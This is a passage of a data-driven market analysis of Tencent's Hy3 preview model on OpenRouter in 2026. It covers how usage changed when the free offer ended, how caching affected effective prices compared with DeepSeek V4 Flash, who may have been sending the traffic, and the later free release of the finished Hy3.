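The daily averages give a clearer picture of the changeover than the weekly ranking does.

| Period | Variant | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 27 April–3 May | Free | 0.43T |
| 4–8 May | Free | 0.54T |
| 11–17 May | Paid | 0.38T |
| 18–24 May | Paid | 0.44T |
| 25–31 May | Paid | 0.43T |
| 1–7 June | Paid | 0.42T |
| 8–14 June | Paid | 0.59T |
| 15–21 June | Paid | 0.52T |

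Use fell by almost 30% between the last free days and the first full paid week. This drop doesn't show in the weekly ranking, where the free variant had 2.68T in the week of 4 May and the paid variant had 2.65T the week after. If both variants are counted in the week of 4 May, weekly volume fell by a quarter, from about 3.5T to 2.65T.

In its first full week, the paid variant had about 70% of the free variant's final daily volume, which was enough to keep Hy3 preview first. If nearly everyone had come only for free tokens, the paid variant would have started close to zero.

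The paid volume doesn't show how many developers stayed. Thousands of people with small projects could have left on 8 May while a few heavy users, no longer limited by the daily cap on free requests, sent far more than before. The total would look much the same as if most users had started to pay. New customers who noticed the model at the top of the ranking could also have replaced some who left.

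It is also unclear from the totals whether Hy3 preview needed the free period to reach first place. At its paid volume of 2.65T a week, it would have beaten Kimi K2.6 in both free weeks, which suggests that free access increased the lead but wasn't the only reason for it. But many of the paying developers had probably tried the model while it was free. Without those two weeks, a new model from a company with little following among OpenRouter's users might have attracted much less paid traffic in May.

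A free variant's usage figures help little with either question, because they drop when the offer ends whether or not its users move to the paid version. 聯合新聞網's *陸AI模型使用熱度稱冠全球 小米MiMo-V2.5最受青睞* reports that when Tencent withdrew the free variant of the finished Hy3 in July, that variant's usage fell 85% to 1.76T tokens, while the paid variant ranked third with 3.94T.

By mid-June, paid use of Hy3 preview was higher than free use had ever been. The paid variant processed 4.14T tokens in the week of 8 June and 3.63T the following week, both more than the 3.5T that the free and paid variants processed together in the week of 4 May.

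OpenRouter's weekly total almost doubled between the week of 27 April and the week of 15 June, from 23.9T to 46.7T, while Hy3 preview's volume rose by only a fifth, so the model's share fell from 12.7% to 7.8%. To keep its original share, it would have needed 5.9T in the week of 15 June, more than the 4.94T that put DeepSeek V4 Flash first that week.

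## Was Hy3 preview popular because it was cheap?

Hy3 preview's low price explains why developers chose it over expensive models, but not why so many chose it over DeepSeek V4 Flash. V4 Flash was about as good, and developers who bought it directly from DeepSeek paid about half as much for input as they would have for Hy3 preview. Max Woolf, a data scientist, made this point in a 26 May 2026 post about Hy3 preview's unexplained success.

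### A model Woolf had never heard of

On 25 May Woolf saw that V4 Flash and Hy3 preview were each processing over 50% more tokens on OpenRouter than Anthropic's Claude. V4 Flash didn't surprise him, since it had a reputation for being fast, cheap and fairly close to the leading models, but he had never heard of Hy3 preview. He searched and found Tencent's announcement and some discussion of the open weights, but very little from people who used the model. Its free period had ended, so developers were paying for the traffic he saw.

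Two people's impressions, which are limited evidence, do not suggest that Hy3 preview was an excellent model that everyone else had overlooked. Woolf tried it informally and put it level with other Chinese models, well below Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5. His post led to freediver's thread *The mysterious Hy3 LLM is topping OpenRouter Model Rankings* on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. One commenter who had used Hy3 preview extensively for coding rated it below a much smaller model on their own computer, because Hy3 preview got stuck in loops and made edits they hadn't asked for.

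Woolf then considered price. A low price can explain why one model is more popular than another only if both do the job about equally well. If price alone mattered, tiny models that cost almost nothing would lead the ranking. GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million input tokens, about 76 times the listed price of Hy3 preview, and developers who paid that much presumably needed something the cheap models couldn't do.

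V4 Flash is a better comparison. OpenRouter's page for the model, *DeepSeek*, has Artificial Analysis's results with reasoning off, which is how most early users seem to have run Hy3 preview. The two models score within 2.5 percentage points of each other on six of their seven shared tests. On the seventh, the simulated phone-support task, V4 Flash scores 94.4% and Hy3 preview 67.5%. So a developer choosing between them on quality had no general reason to pick Hy3 preview and, for some agents, had a good reason to pick V4 Flash.

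### Why listed prices mislead

OpenRouter listed Hy3 preview at $0.066 per million input tokens in May. V4 Flash's listed price was $0.10, so Hy3 preview looked a third cheaper.

Few developers paid the listed price for all their input, because much of it was text the model had already processed. A language model keeps no memory between requests, so an agent has to resend the whole conversation at each step. Woolf calculated from Hy3 preview's traffic that 98% of its tokens were input.

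Prompt caching lets the provider avoid processing all that text from the beginning each time. The provider stores the keys and values described earlier, and when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, it loads them and processes only what comes after. The match has to start at the first token, so putting the current time at the top of every request can prevent the provider from using the cache for anything below it. In an example from OpenRouter's *Prompt Caching*, 10,318 of a request's 10,339 input tokens come from the cache.

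Providers charge less for cached tokens, but the discount varies widely. Woolf wrote that the big American companies typically charge 10% of the normal input price. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* confirms that figure for GPT-5.2, although the rate for the older GPT-4o is 50%. SiliconFlow, the only provider of Hy3 preview at the time, charged 44%. DeepSeek charged 2% for V4 Flash.

Woolf credited DeepSeek's low rate to a new way of storing keys and values. Storage adds to providers' costs, and by the earlier calculation, Hy3 preview needs about 33 GB of it for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), Hugging Face called efficient handling of long contexts the main innovation of DeepSeek's new models.

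### What developers actually paid

The average price of input after caching is

effective price = listed price × [(1 − h) + c × h],

where h is the share of input that comes from the cache and c is the cached rate as a fraction of the listed price. The first term in the brackets covers new text at full price, and the second covers cached text at the discount.

OpenRouter publishes effective prices, so the formula can be used to find h. For Hy3 preview, Woolf reported an effective price of $0.034:

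0.034 = 0.066 × [(1 − h) + 0.44 × h]

0.515 = 1 − 0.56 × h

h = 0.87.

About 87% of Hy3 preview's input therefore came from the cache. The effective price of V4 Flash from DeepSeek was $0.018. The listed price to use here is the $0.14 in DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, because the $0.10 above was another provider's. DeepSeek's cached price was $0.0028, which confirms the 2% rate. The same calculation gives h = 0.89 for V4 Flash.

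| Per million tokens | Hy3 preview | V4 Flash from DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Listed input price | $0.066 | $0.14 |
| Cached input price | $0.029 | $0.0028 |
| Share of input from cache | 87% | 89% |
| Effective input price | $0.034 | $0.018 |
| Output price | $0.26 | $0.28 |
| All tokens, at 98% input | $0.039 | $0.023 |

The two services had nearly the same share of cached input. DeepSeek's listed price was twice as high, but it was cheaper overall because it charged about a tenth as much for each cached token.

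Output is 2% of the tokens but costs far more per token than input, so it makes up about 14% of the bill for Hy3 preview and 24% for DeepSeek's V4 Flash. With output included, as in the last row, Hy3 preview cost about two thirds more than V4 Flash, a smaller gap than in input prices alone.

These are averages, and OpenRouter calculated the effective prices from a single hour of traffic. Which service was cheaper for a given developer depended on how much of their text repeated. By the two formulas, DeepSeek's service had the lower input price when more than about 74% of the input was cached, and otherwise Hy3 preview did.

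The software-repair agent from the earlier example sends 6.95 million input tokens per repair, but only 119,000 of them are new. It sends 20,000 at the first step and adds 1,000 at each of the next 99. Up to 98% of its input can therefore come from the cache.

| Cost of one repair | Hy3 preview | V4 Flash from DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing cached | $0.47 | $0.98 |
| All repeated text cached | $0.22 | $0.05 |

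A program that read a million different documents once each would be close to the first row, and its developer would have saved money with Hy3 preview. But 87% of Hy3 preview's input was cached, so its traffic must have come largely from agents, or from programs that sent the same long instructions with every request.

The low price didn't last. By November 2026 OpenRouter listed Hy3 preview, now from a different provider, at $0.18, or $0.06 for cached input, and 44.2% of input was cached. The formula gives an effective price of $0.127, which matches the one OpenRouter published and is almost four times what Woolf found in May.

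### Who could get DeepSeek's price?

Developers got the $0.018 price only if their requests went to DeepSeek, one of 13 companies that offered V4 Flash through OpenRouter. Woolf pointed out that some apps don't let users choose a provider. OpenRouter's default rule did little to send requests to DeepSeek, because it favours cheaper providers, weighting each by the inverse square of its price. If the rule uses listed prices, as the example in OpenRouter's documentation suggests, DeepSeek at $0.14 was only about half as likely to get an ordinary request as a provider at $0.10.

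OpenRouter tries to keep sending a conversation to a provider that has cached it. Unless the developer labels the conversation with a session ID, this starts only after the first cache hit. OpenRouter then stays with the provider that produced that hit, even if another would be cheaper.

In *How a Missing Config Line Cost Me 38x More*, the developer Platonov describes discovering by accident that the cost of using a model on OpenRouter can depend on the provider. Platonov's coding agent used DeepSeek's models through OpenRouter. When Platonov deleted the setting that chose DeepSeek as the provider, OpenRouter switched to the only other provider the account allowed, and the cost of V4 Flash rose from $0.011 to $0.046 per million tokens, input and output combined. The 38-fold increase in the title was for the larger V4 Pro.

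Other developers had reasons to avoid DeepSeek. According to OpenRouter's data policies, DeepSeek may train on customers' prompts, and Woolf noted that some organisations may not legally be able to send their data to a Chinese company. They could still use Hy3 preview through SiliconFlow, which Woolf described as based in Singapore. But a ban on all Chinese software, like the one a Hacker News commenter faced at work, would exclude both models.

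Commenters in freediver's thread also disagreed about whether OpenRouter's users got the full benefit of DeepSeek's caching. One argued that DeepSeek gave its discounts only to direct customers, but later checked and found the same cached price of $0.0028 on OpenRouter and from DeepSeek directly. Another said that OpenRouter interfered with caching and that using DeepSeek directly would give two to three times as many cached tokens. A third suggested that OpenRouter's default settings could hide DeepSeek from the list of providers.

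In Platonov's logs, with DeepSeek chosen as provider, 27.19 million of 28.20 million input tokens (96.4%) came from the cache, so going directly to DeepSeek could not have doubled the cached share. At DeepSeek's own prices, the cached, uncached and output tokens come to $0.3236, exactly the cost logged. OpenRouter therefore passed on the whole discount, apart from its fee on credit.

The advice to go direct could still be right for someone who let OpenRouter choose the provider. In November, the share of V4 Flash input that was cached ranged from 33% to 71% across providers, so switching from the provider with the lowest share to a service like the one in Platonov's logs would nearly triple that share. OpenRouter (2026) acknowledged in July that going direct can be cheaper for steady traffic to a single provider.

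### How much does price explain?

Buyers were paying more attention to cost. In a survey for VentureBeat's *How DeepSeek's radical architecture is shattering Silicon Valley's token moat*, the share of business users who named cost per token or licensing as their main criterion for choosing a model rose from 25.4% in January to 36.7% in March. Only performance ranked higher. The survey had 65 respondents, so the size of the rise is uncertain, but OpenRouter's traffic moved in the same direction. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Is Earning Agentic Token Share* (2026), an analysis of 450 trillion tokens, attributes DeepSeek's growth to low prices combined with enough quality for agents.

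That helps explain why cheap Chinese models as a group did well, but not why Hy3 preview was ahead of V4 Flash until mid-May. Developers who could use DeepSeek's service would mostly have paid less there. Those who couldn't would have used other providers of V4 Flash, which charged 20% to 50% of their input price for cached text. At a listed price of $0.10 and with 87% of input cached, they would have paid an average of $0.03 to $0.06 per million input tokens. Hy3 preview's $0.034 was near the bottom of this range, so it was a sensible choice for these developers, though not clearly cheaper.

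Price is more convincing as a reason to stay with Hy3 preview. Woolf wondered whether the model was popular simply because it was cheap and had built up a following while it was free. A developer whose agent already worked with it paid about 22 cents per repair once the free period ended. Switching to V4 Flash might have saved 17 cents per repair, but testing a new model takes time, and the savings on a few dozen repairs a week wouldn't justify it.

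This argument is weaker for bigger customers. At the average prices in the table, a company that sent a trillion tokens a week would have paid about $39,000 a week for Hy3 preview and $23,000 for DeepSeek's V4 Flash. To save about $16,000 a week, most companies would at least test V4 Flash. If much of the traffic came from very large customers, they probably couldn't use DeepSeek's service, hadn't noticed how cheap it was, or had some other reason to prefer Hy3 preview.

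### Did V4 Flash spike once people noticed the price?

Woolf wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if V4 Flash's usage spiked within a few weeks, once people noticed its pricing. V4 Flash had already taken first place the week before, and it stayed there for seven weeks, from 18 May to 5 July (宋, 2026, *连续七周增长！中国大模型周调用量达27.58万亿Token，是美国的四倍以上*). The finished Hy3 then overtook it during a free offer.

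V4 Flash grew fastest before Woolf's post, so its long run at the top is weaker evidence for the forecast than it looks. It had 3% of OpenRouter's traffic in the week of 27 April and 12% in the week of 18 May. Six weeks later it had 11%. Its volume had risen by more than half, but OpenRouter's total had risen even faster.

Some developers may have noticed the price well before Woolf did. DeepSeek announced price cuts on two consecutive days shortly before 經濟通 reported on V4 Flash on 4 May, and the second lowered the cached price to 0.02 yuan, or about $0.0028. V4 Flash then grew rapidly, but it was also less than two weeks old, so we can't tell from the timing how much of the growth came from the price and how much from the usual interest in a new release.

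V4 Flash's usage did jump in August. It was already first in the week of 27 July, with 7.22 trillion tokens, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 Flash tops OpenRouter weekly ranking with 7.22 trillion tokens* (2026). At the end of that week, DeepSeek released an updated version with the same size and design but new training that made it much better at agent tasks. In the next count, the new version had 8.83 trillion tokens and the old one 5.88 trillion, according to 每日经济新闻 (National Business Daily)'s *中国AI大模型调用量连续十五周领跑* (2026). Together they had 21% of OpenRouter's traffic, about twice V4 Flash's share in early July. Developers had known the price for months, so the improvement in quality is a likelier cause than price.

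## Who was sending the traffic?

Nobody appears to have publicly identified the customers behind Hy3 preview's traffic. Thousands of accounts must have sent it during the free weeks, unless OpenRouter waived its limits for someone. Far fewer customers, perhaps only one, could have sent it during the paid weeks. Almost none of the paid traffic came from the well-known apps that developers use on OpenRouter.

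### What Woolf found

On 25 May Woolf searched OpenRouter's public data for signs of who was using the paid variant. The five apps that sent it the most tokens accounted for less than 1% of its activity. Use had been steady since 8 May, so a single burst of work couldn't explain the ranking. The model was also popular in fields other than programming. All the traffic went through one provider, SiliconFlow, which had previously handled relatively little OpenRouter traffic.

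SiliconFlow's sudden growth is the easiest of these findings to explain. Tencent was giving the model away, and SiliconFlow was the only provider, perhaps because the licence put others off, so all of the model's OpenRouter traffic went through it. In the week of 27 April, it handled about 5 million tokens a second. SiliconFlow must have set aside a lot of hardware, so it presumably expected heavy use. Design for Online later listed GMICloud as a second provider, and by November GMICloud was the only one left, according to OpenRouter.

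The app figure is harder to interpret because OpenRouter can tell which app sent a request only if the app identifies itself. According to OpenRouter's *App attribution*, apps do this by including an HTTP-Referer header, a line in the request that gives the app's web address. If the header is missing, OpenRouter leaves the traffic out of its app rankings but still counts it in the model ranking. The headers were optional according to the spring 2026 documentation, and according to newer documentation, developers can also hide an app from the public lists.

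The maker of a public app gains publicity from the header, while a company that uses OpenRouter inside its own software gains little. The maker can also build the header into the app so that every user's traffic counts towards it. Willison (2025), in *Usage charts for my LLM tool against OpenRouter*, described doing this for a plugin. The plugin's page combined the traffic of all its users. Its chart for July 2025 showed 480 million tokens for one small Qwen model and 31.7 million for a Google model, but Willison guessed that a single person was behind the Qwen traffic.

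### Tencent's list of top apps

Tencent's X post *腾讯Hy在X:发布两周后,Hy3预览版成为OpenRouter周排行榜第一名* (2026), published on 6 May during the free period, listed Hermes Agent, Claude Code, Kilo Code, OpenClaw and Cline as the top apps running Hy3 preview. All five are agents. Hermes Agent and OpenClaw are general assistants that keep working in the background, and the other three write code.

Tencent's list is consistent with Woolf's finding. Tencent ranked the apps without giving their share of the traffic, and an app can come first among those that identify themselves while sending very little of the total. Tencent's list also covered the free variant, while Woolf's figure was for the paid one.

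Still, less than 1% is remarkably low. The table shows how many billions of tokens a day Tencent's five apps sent to all models on OpenRouter. The first column comes from *OpenRouter Coding Leaderboard* (2026), and the others come from copies of OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* and *App & Agent Rankings*. The copies' dates are estimated from their contents.

| App | 4 May | About 12 May | About 23 May |
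|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 217 | 291 | 419 |
| OpenClaw | 240 | 211 | 148 |
| Kilo Code | 160 | 166 | 143 |
| Claude Code | 84 | 60 | 55 |
| Cline | 22 | 22 | 25 |
| Total | 723 | 750 | 790 |
| Share of OpenRouter's traffic | 20% | 20% | 19% |

*OpenRouter Coding Leaderboard* describes its figures as all-time totals, but they must be daily, since Kilo Code's figure fell from 188 billion on 28 April to 160 billion on 4 May.

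These five apps sent about a fifth of all OpenRouter traffic throughout May. If the paid variant's customers had been typical of OpenRouter, its top five apps would have sent roughly a fifth of its traffic too. So its customers were unusual, and most of them probably used their own software.

This seems to conflict with a comment on Hacker News, where a user reported that, according to OpenRouter's page of apps using Hy3 preview, Hermes Agent accounted for 65% of the model's usage over the previous three weeks. The page lists only public apps, so the 65% was probably Hermes Agent's share of their traffic, in which case both figures can be right. If it was a share of all traffic, Woolf's figure was wrong and most of the usage came from Hermes Agent's users. Hermes Agent was big enough for that to be possible. It would have needed to send Hy3 preview about 2 trillion tokens in the week of 18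 May, roughly two thirds of its total OpenRouter traffic.

### How many accounts did the free weeks need?

OpenRouter's limits on free use set a minimum number of accounts. In the week of 27 April the free variant processed 3.03T tokens, or 433 billion a day, and an ordinary account could make at most 1,000 free requests a day. If the average request had 50,000 tokens,

433 billion ÷ 50,000 = 8.66 million requests a day,

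which takes about 8,700 accounts, all of them using their full allowance every day.

The result depends on the size of the requests. CodeSOTA (2026) recorded 41.29 trillion tokens and 422.4 million requests for Hermes Agent over 30 days in the summer, an average of about 98,000 tokens per request. The average for Kilo Code was about 82,000 tokens, based on figures in CodeSOTA's *Kilo Code* (2026). Both averages cover all models, so requests to Hy3 preview may have been shorter or longer.

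| Average tokens per request | Minimum number of accounts |
|---|---|
| 6,400 (OpenRouter's average in late 2025) | 67,600 |
| 50,000 | 8,700 |
| 82,000 (Kilo Code) | 5,300 |
| 98,000 (Hermes Agent) | 4,400 |
| 262,144 (the longest Hy3 preview accepts) | 1,650 |

The last row gives the smallest number of accounts that could have produced the traffic under the normal limits. An account that filled the model's whole context 1,000 times a day would use 262 million tokens, or 0.06% of the free variant's traffic. The true number of accounts was probably much higher than any of these minimums, because few people use their full daily allowance and many accounts have a much lower one.

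A single customer can't account for the traffic during the weeks when the model was free unless OpenRouter had waived its limit on free use, because opening extra accounts doesn't raise that limit. There is no direct evidence that OpenRouter waived it for anyone using Hy3 preview.

### Developers who tried it free and stayed

Thousands of developers may have tried the model while it was free, liked it and started to pay. The first half of this explanation fits the free weeks well, since it explains the number of accounts and Tencent's list of agents that individuals can install and run themselves. Tencent's post also ranked the model first for tool calls and coding, as one would expect if people were using it in agents. SuanNi's *Hermes Agent Overtakes OpenClaw to Lead Global Token Consumption* listed Hy3 preview among the five models that Hermes Agent used most that month.

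The second half doesn't fit the traffic data. If people had kept using the model in Hermes Agent or Kilo Code, those apps' headers would have shown up in the paid variant's traffic. Hermes Agent had 629 billion tokens in OpenRouter's daily figures on 26 May (Smith, 2026, *Hermes Agent Leads Global Token Use. What Does That Actually Mean?*). The paid variant processed about 430 billion a day that week. By Woolf's figure, less than 1% of that, or under 4.3 billion, came from Hermes Agent, which is also less than 1% of Hermes Agent's own tokens. Most of its users seem to have stopped using Hy3 preview when the free period ended, or never used it much.

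The best explanation is that the developers who stayed were the ones with their own software. There need not have been many of them. One commenter in freediver's Hacker News thread reported sending almost 2 billion tokens a day from a software business they ran alone. About 210 businesses sending that much would have matched the paid variant's 0.42 trillion tokens a day in early June, each paying around $77 a day.

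This version is quite plausible. A couple of hundred small businesses could have tried the model independently, kept it because it worked and never written about it. That would explain why Woolf found little discussion online and why the model was popular in several fields. But it would also mean that the model had a few hundred heavy users rather than the broad following the ranking seems to suggest.

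### One company with a lot of text to process

Woolf guessed that a single large app, unconnected with Tencent, was using Hy3 preview to process data and not just to write code. One large customer could easily produce steady traffic that comes from no public app and draws no discussion.

The make-up of the traffic fits too. About 98% of the tokens were input, and about 87% of the input came from the cache. A company that sorts messages or product listings could produce both percentages if each request contained the same 8,700 tokens of instructions and examples, followed by 1,300 tokens of new text, and the model replied with 200 tokens. At this size, the 2.94T tokens of the week of 1 June would be about 41 million requests a day, so the company would have to be a large online business. Agents can produce the same percentages with fewer, longer requests, so the figures don't show which kind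 of program sent the traffic.

Such a company could have afforded the bill. At May's average price of about $0.0385 per million tokens, input and output combined, the week would have cost

2.94 million × $0.0385 ≈ $113,000.

By early June OpenRouter listed slightly lower prices, which would bring the total down to about $106,000 if caching stayed the same. Either figure comes to between $5 million and $6 million a year, which is a lot for a start-up but an ordinary expense for a big internet company.

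It's less clear why a customer of that size would have used OpenRouter. SiliconFlow advertised the model on its own site for agents in production, and buying directly would have avoided OpenRouter's 5.5% fee on credit, which adds about $6,200 to a week's bill of $113,000. OpenRouter couldn't offer its usual advantage, a second provider if the first one fails, while SiliconFlow was the only provider. The customer may have negotiated a lower fee, or used OpenRouter for many models and wanted a single bill.

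The free weeks are a bigger difficulty for the idea that a single company sent most of the traffic. A company could have been the main user then only if it was exempt from the limits. Volume in the first full paid week was about 70% of the free variant's final level, so a company without an exemption must have arrived after 8 May and replaced most of the departing free traffic within days, which would be quite a coincidence.

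Other evidence also suggests that the same customers used the model before and after the switch from free to paid. Input made up almost the same share of tokens in the archived day of free traffic as in the paid traffic, and both shares were above OpenRouter's average. Customers also switched quickly: according to OpenRouter, the paid variant had processed 1.3T tokens by about 12 May, after roughly four days that included a weekend. The largest customers had probably prepared for the change, which OpenRouter had announced in advance. Companies with software in regular use are more likely to prepare than people trying out a free model.

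A mixture of users fits the evidence best. During the free weeks, the traffic probably came from thousands of casual users, most of whom left, and from some businesses that were testing the model for regular work and stayed. We can't tell from the public data whether there were two hundred such businesses or one very large one.

### Why OpenRouter doesn't show user numbers

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, complained in freediver's thread that OpenRouter publishes token counts but not the number of users. Without user numbers, he pointed out, nobody can tell whether a surprising model leads because it is popular or because one very large customer switched to it.

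A co-founder of OpenRouter replied that the company should do something about this, but that users are hard to define. The co-founder, who was not writing about Hy3 preview specifically, said that a very large app can account for much of a model's volume, and that such an app almost always has many users of its own. For example, Cursor, a popular programming tool, could count as one user or as millions.

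Willison would count it as one, because a single company chose the model for everyone. Another commenter objected that an experienced team's choice after careful testing is better evidence about a model than the choice of one person who wants something new to play with. Counting independent decisions is a good way to measure how widely developers prefer a model, though not how much they tested it.

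One commenter proposed counting the API keys that had spent at least $100. At May's prices $100 bought about 2.6 billion tokens, so at most about 1,130 keys could have spent that much on Hy3 preview in the week of 1 June. A count of 200 would have supported the story of many small businesses, and a count of 3 would have supported Woolf's guess. A company can use several keys, so the count would only approximate the number of companies.

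Another commenter wanted a chart of money spent and expected Claude to dominate it. Such a chart would have left out Hy3 preview's usage during its free weeks, but it wouldn't have shown how many customers paid for the rest.

### An app that changed its default model

A popular app can push a model up the ranking within days. Woolf's example was Grok Code Fast 1, the first coding model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which Kilo Code offered free in September 2025. Kilo Code reported in *A wild week* that the model reached the top of OpenRouter's ranking within 96 hours and made up 66% of Kilo Code's usage. Kilo Code processed 169 billion of the model's tokens in four days.

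Woolf described this as an app changing its default model. Kilo Code put more emphasis on the price and said that the response led xAI to extend the free offer. The two effects are hard to separate, since an app that recommends a free model gives its users two reasons to try it.

Kilo Code promoted Hy3 preview in a similar way. Its page for the model labelled it "Recommended" and listed it as free, and a Hacker News commenter was still pointing to that offer in late May. But Kilo Code can't have been the main source of the traffic. In late May it sent about 143 billion tokens a day to all models on OpenRouter, a third of what Hy3 preview's paid variant alone processed. Based on Woolf's figure, it accounted for less than 1% of the traffic.

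Tencent's five apps could have accounted for more of the traffic in the free weeks, since together they sent more tokens on 4 May than the free variant processed in a day. But their totals show little sign of a sudden switch to Hy3 preview. Between 28 April and 4 May, while Hy3 preview's use was growing quickly, Kilo Code's total fell and Hermes Agent's rose by only 39 billion tokens. This evidence is inconclusive, because users could have moved from other models to Hy3 preview without changing their app's total.

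An app that sent no headers could also have made Hy3 preview its default model. It would look just like the large customer in Woolf's guess, and if it had many users, their different tasks would explain why Hy3 preview was popular in several fields.

### Could someone have bought the ranking?

One commenter in freediver's thread suggested that the traffic might be a "recycling/ad experiment", because the model had only one provider and its usage was similar in the free and paid periods. The commenter, who gave no evidence, presumably used "recycling" to mean that someone connected with the provider was paying for requests and getting most of the money back.

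Tencent could have afforded to fake the traffic. Woolf thought the steady use showed that the traffic was either genuine or very expensive to fake, but $113,000 a week is little for a company of Tencent's size. All the paid traffic from 8 May to 21 June, about 20T tokens, would have cost less than $800,000 at May's prices. Faking it would have cost SiliconFlow even less. OpenRouter passes the token price on to the provider, so SiliconFlow would have paid only OpenRouter's fee and the cost of running the model.

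The make-up of the traffic doesn't rule out faking either, but it isn't evidence of it. Hy3 preview's traffic had long, repeated inputs and short answers. Someone trying to raise a token count cheaply would produce that pattern, but so do agents and data processing.

The late May rankings make this explanation unlikely. In the week of 25 May, Hy3 preview finished second, about 0.07T tokens behind the leader, a gap that would have cost around $3,000 to close at the model's average price. Anyone already spending more than $100,000 a week to keep the model at the top would surely have spent a few thousand more. The model's volume also kept growing after Tencent's announcement to investors on 13 May and peaked a month later, when it ranked only third.

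Subsidy certainly played a part, since the free tokens cost money to produce and someone other than the developers who used them paid for it. But Tencent advertised the offer openly.

### By September the traffic had gone

Hy3 preview's large customers soon left. In the week of 15 June, the model averaged about 520 billion tokens a day. Enterprise DNA's *Hy3 preview* (2026), a directory entry with daily figures from OpenRouter, shows 695 million on 19 September, a drop of more than 99.8% in three months. By 20 November, traffic had fallen to 330 million.

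The remaining use was also different. Requests in September averaged about 6,000 tokens, close to the average for all of OpenRouter in late 2025. In November only 44% of the input came from the cache, half the share in May, and on 20 November the model made about 2,500 tool calls in 58,700 requests. The customers who sent long, repetitive text had left, and the remaining requests look like ordinary small-scale use.

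Users had good reasons to leave the preview. Tencent released the finished Hy3 in July, and by September the preview's listed price had almost tripled. Either change could have led one large company or hundreds of small ones to leave, so we can't tell from the fall in traffic how many users there were. But if thousands of developers had built the preview into their programs, some would probably have forgotten to update them, leaving more than a fraction of a percent of the traffic.

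## What happened when Tencent gave away the finished model in July 2026?

The finished Hy3 led OpenRouter's ranking for the two weeks when developers could use it free, then fell to third when they had to pay. About 42% of its traffic remained after the change, compared with about 70% for Hy3 preview in May.

Tencent released the model on 6 July under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. OpenRouter's page for the free variant had the notice "Going away July 21, 2026", so developers again knew the end date in advance. The free offer lasted about as long as the one in spring, and the model had the same size and design as the preview, so July was close to a repeat of the spring experiment.

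### A better model, and a higher price on OpenRouter

After collecting feedback on the preview from more than 50 products, Tencent trained the finished model with more reinforcement learning and better data. In Tencent's internal tests, the share of answers with made-up information fell from 12.5% to 5.4%, and the rate of problems in long conversations fell from 17.4% to 7.9%. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, rose from 74.4% to 78%. Tencent also made the model better at recovering from failed tool calls, which matters for agents.

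Reports of the price differ because Tencent's own cloud and OpenRouter charged different amounts. Caixin's *Tencent Launches Final Hunyuan 3 Model With Free AI-Agent Feature* (2026) reported that Tencent had slashed its fees for developers. That was true on Tencent's cloud, where the preview had cost about $0.18 per million input tokens. The Standard's *Tencents Hunyuan releases Hy3 available on WorkBuddy and more* gives the new price as 1 yuan, or about $0.15. On OpenRouter, however, the finished model cost about twice as much as the preview had in May.

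| Price per million tokens | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Hy3 preview on OpenRouter, May | $0.066 | $0.26 |
| Hy3 on Tencent's cloud, July | about $0.15 | about $0.60 |
| Hy3 on OpenRouter, August | $0.129 | $0.534 |
| Hy3 on OpenRouter, December | $0.132 | $0.528 |

The August prices come from an announcement by Tencent (2026), and the December prices from OpenRouter's page for the model.

The increase was smaller for customers who sent a lot of repeated text. Tencent's cloud charged 25% of the input price for cached tokens, while SiliconFlow had charged 44% for the preview. If the 25% rate also applied on OpenRouter, a customer with the preview's typical traffic would have paid about $0.055 per million tokens, input and output combined, which is about 40% more than the preview's $0.039.

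### Two weeks in first place

The free variant processed 6.13T tokens in its first week and ended DeepSeek V4 Flash's seven weeks at the top. It was only 3% ahead of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, which had 5.95T. A week later its volume had almost doubled to 11.5T (宋, 2026, *调用量连续八周增长！中国大模型单周包揽全球前五*), and its lead over MiMo had grown to 25%.

| Week | Free variant | Paid variant | All of OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|---|
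| 6–12 July | 6.13T (1st) | – | 54.6T |
| 13–19 July | 11.5T (1st) | under 0.36T | 62.2T |
| 20–26 July | 1.76T (9th) | 3.94T (3rd) | 58.0T |
| 27 July–2 August | – | 4.82T (3rd) | 56.8T |
| 3–9 August | – | 8.05T (2nd) | 69.0T |
| 31 August–6 September | – | 3.99T (7th) | 115T |

The total for the first week is uncertain. National Business Daily reported 54.6T, but the growth rate it published a week later implies 52.6T.

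At its peak, the free variant had 18.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, a larger share than the preview ever had. If requests averaged 50,000 tokens and OpenRouter's usual limits applied, that volume needed at least 33,000 accounts, almost four times the number the same calculation gives for the preview's first full week.

DeepSeek V4 Flash lost first place to Hy3 even though its traffic barely changed, falling by 2% in the week of 6 July and rising by 2% the week after. So most of the traffic that put Hy3 ahead was new or came from other models.

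Tencent said in August that Hy3 had ranked first on OpenRouter within a week of launch, which is correct, but its announcement didn't mention that the model was free at the time. Tencent also said Hy3 had received more than 68 times as many API calls as the previous generation. TechNode described this as growth after the model moved from preview to final version, but 界面新闻's *超7万亿！DeepSeek V4 Flash单周调用量登顶全球第一* reports that the comparison was with the older Hy2. A 68-fold rise from the preview's volume in mid-June would have been about 247T a week, four times OpenRouter's entire traffic.

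### A 999% rise in a week when use halved

The paid variant's volume rose by more than 999% in the week of 20 July, according to 东方财富网's *14.1倍领先！中国AI大模型周调用量领跑全球* (2026), a reprint of National Business Daily's count. Almost all of that rise came from the closure of the free variant, which meant that everyone who wanted to keep using Hy3 on OpenRouter had to move to the paid one. Until then, few developers had a reason to pay, except perhaps those who needed more than 1,000 requests a day.

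A rise of more than 999% to 3.94T means the paid variant had processed less than 0.36T the week before. National Business Daily also reported "over 999%" for MiMo-V2.5 at the start of June, so this is probably the largest increase OpenRouter displays. The true percentage could be far higher. For example, it would be 3,840% from a base of 0.1T.

Hy3's traffic across both variants fell by about half that week, from between 11.5T and 11.9T to 5.7T. But Caixin's *Business Brief (Aug. 3)* (2026) reported a surge of more than 999% "after being open-sourced". Tencent had published the weights on 6 July, two weeks before the jump, so the end of the free offer is a much better explanation. The figure was also a week old by 3 August, when 每日经济新闻 published a count that showed Hy3 up 22%.

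Even the 22% rise came mostly from extra days of normal use, since the paid variant's daily average barely changed. The free variant's last 1.76T tokens were about one day's traffic at the previous week's rate, so it probably closed around the start of 21 July. That would have given the paid variant five or six days of normal use in the week of 20 July and seven in the next.

### How much traffic survived each free period

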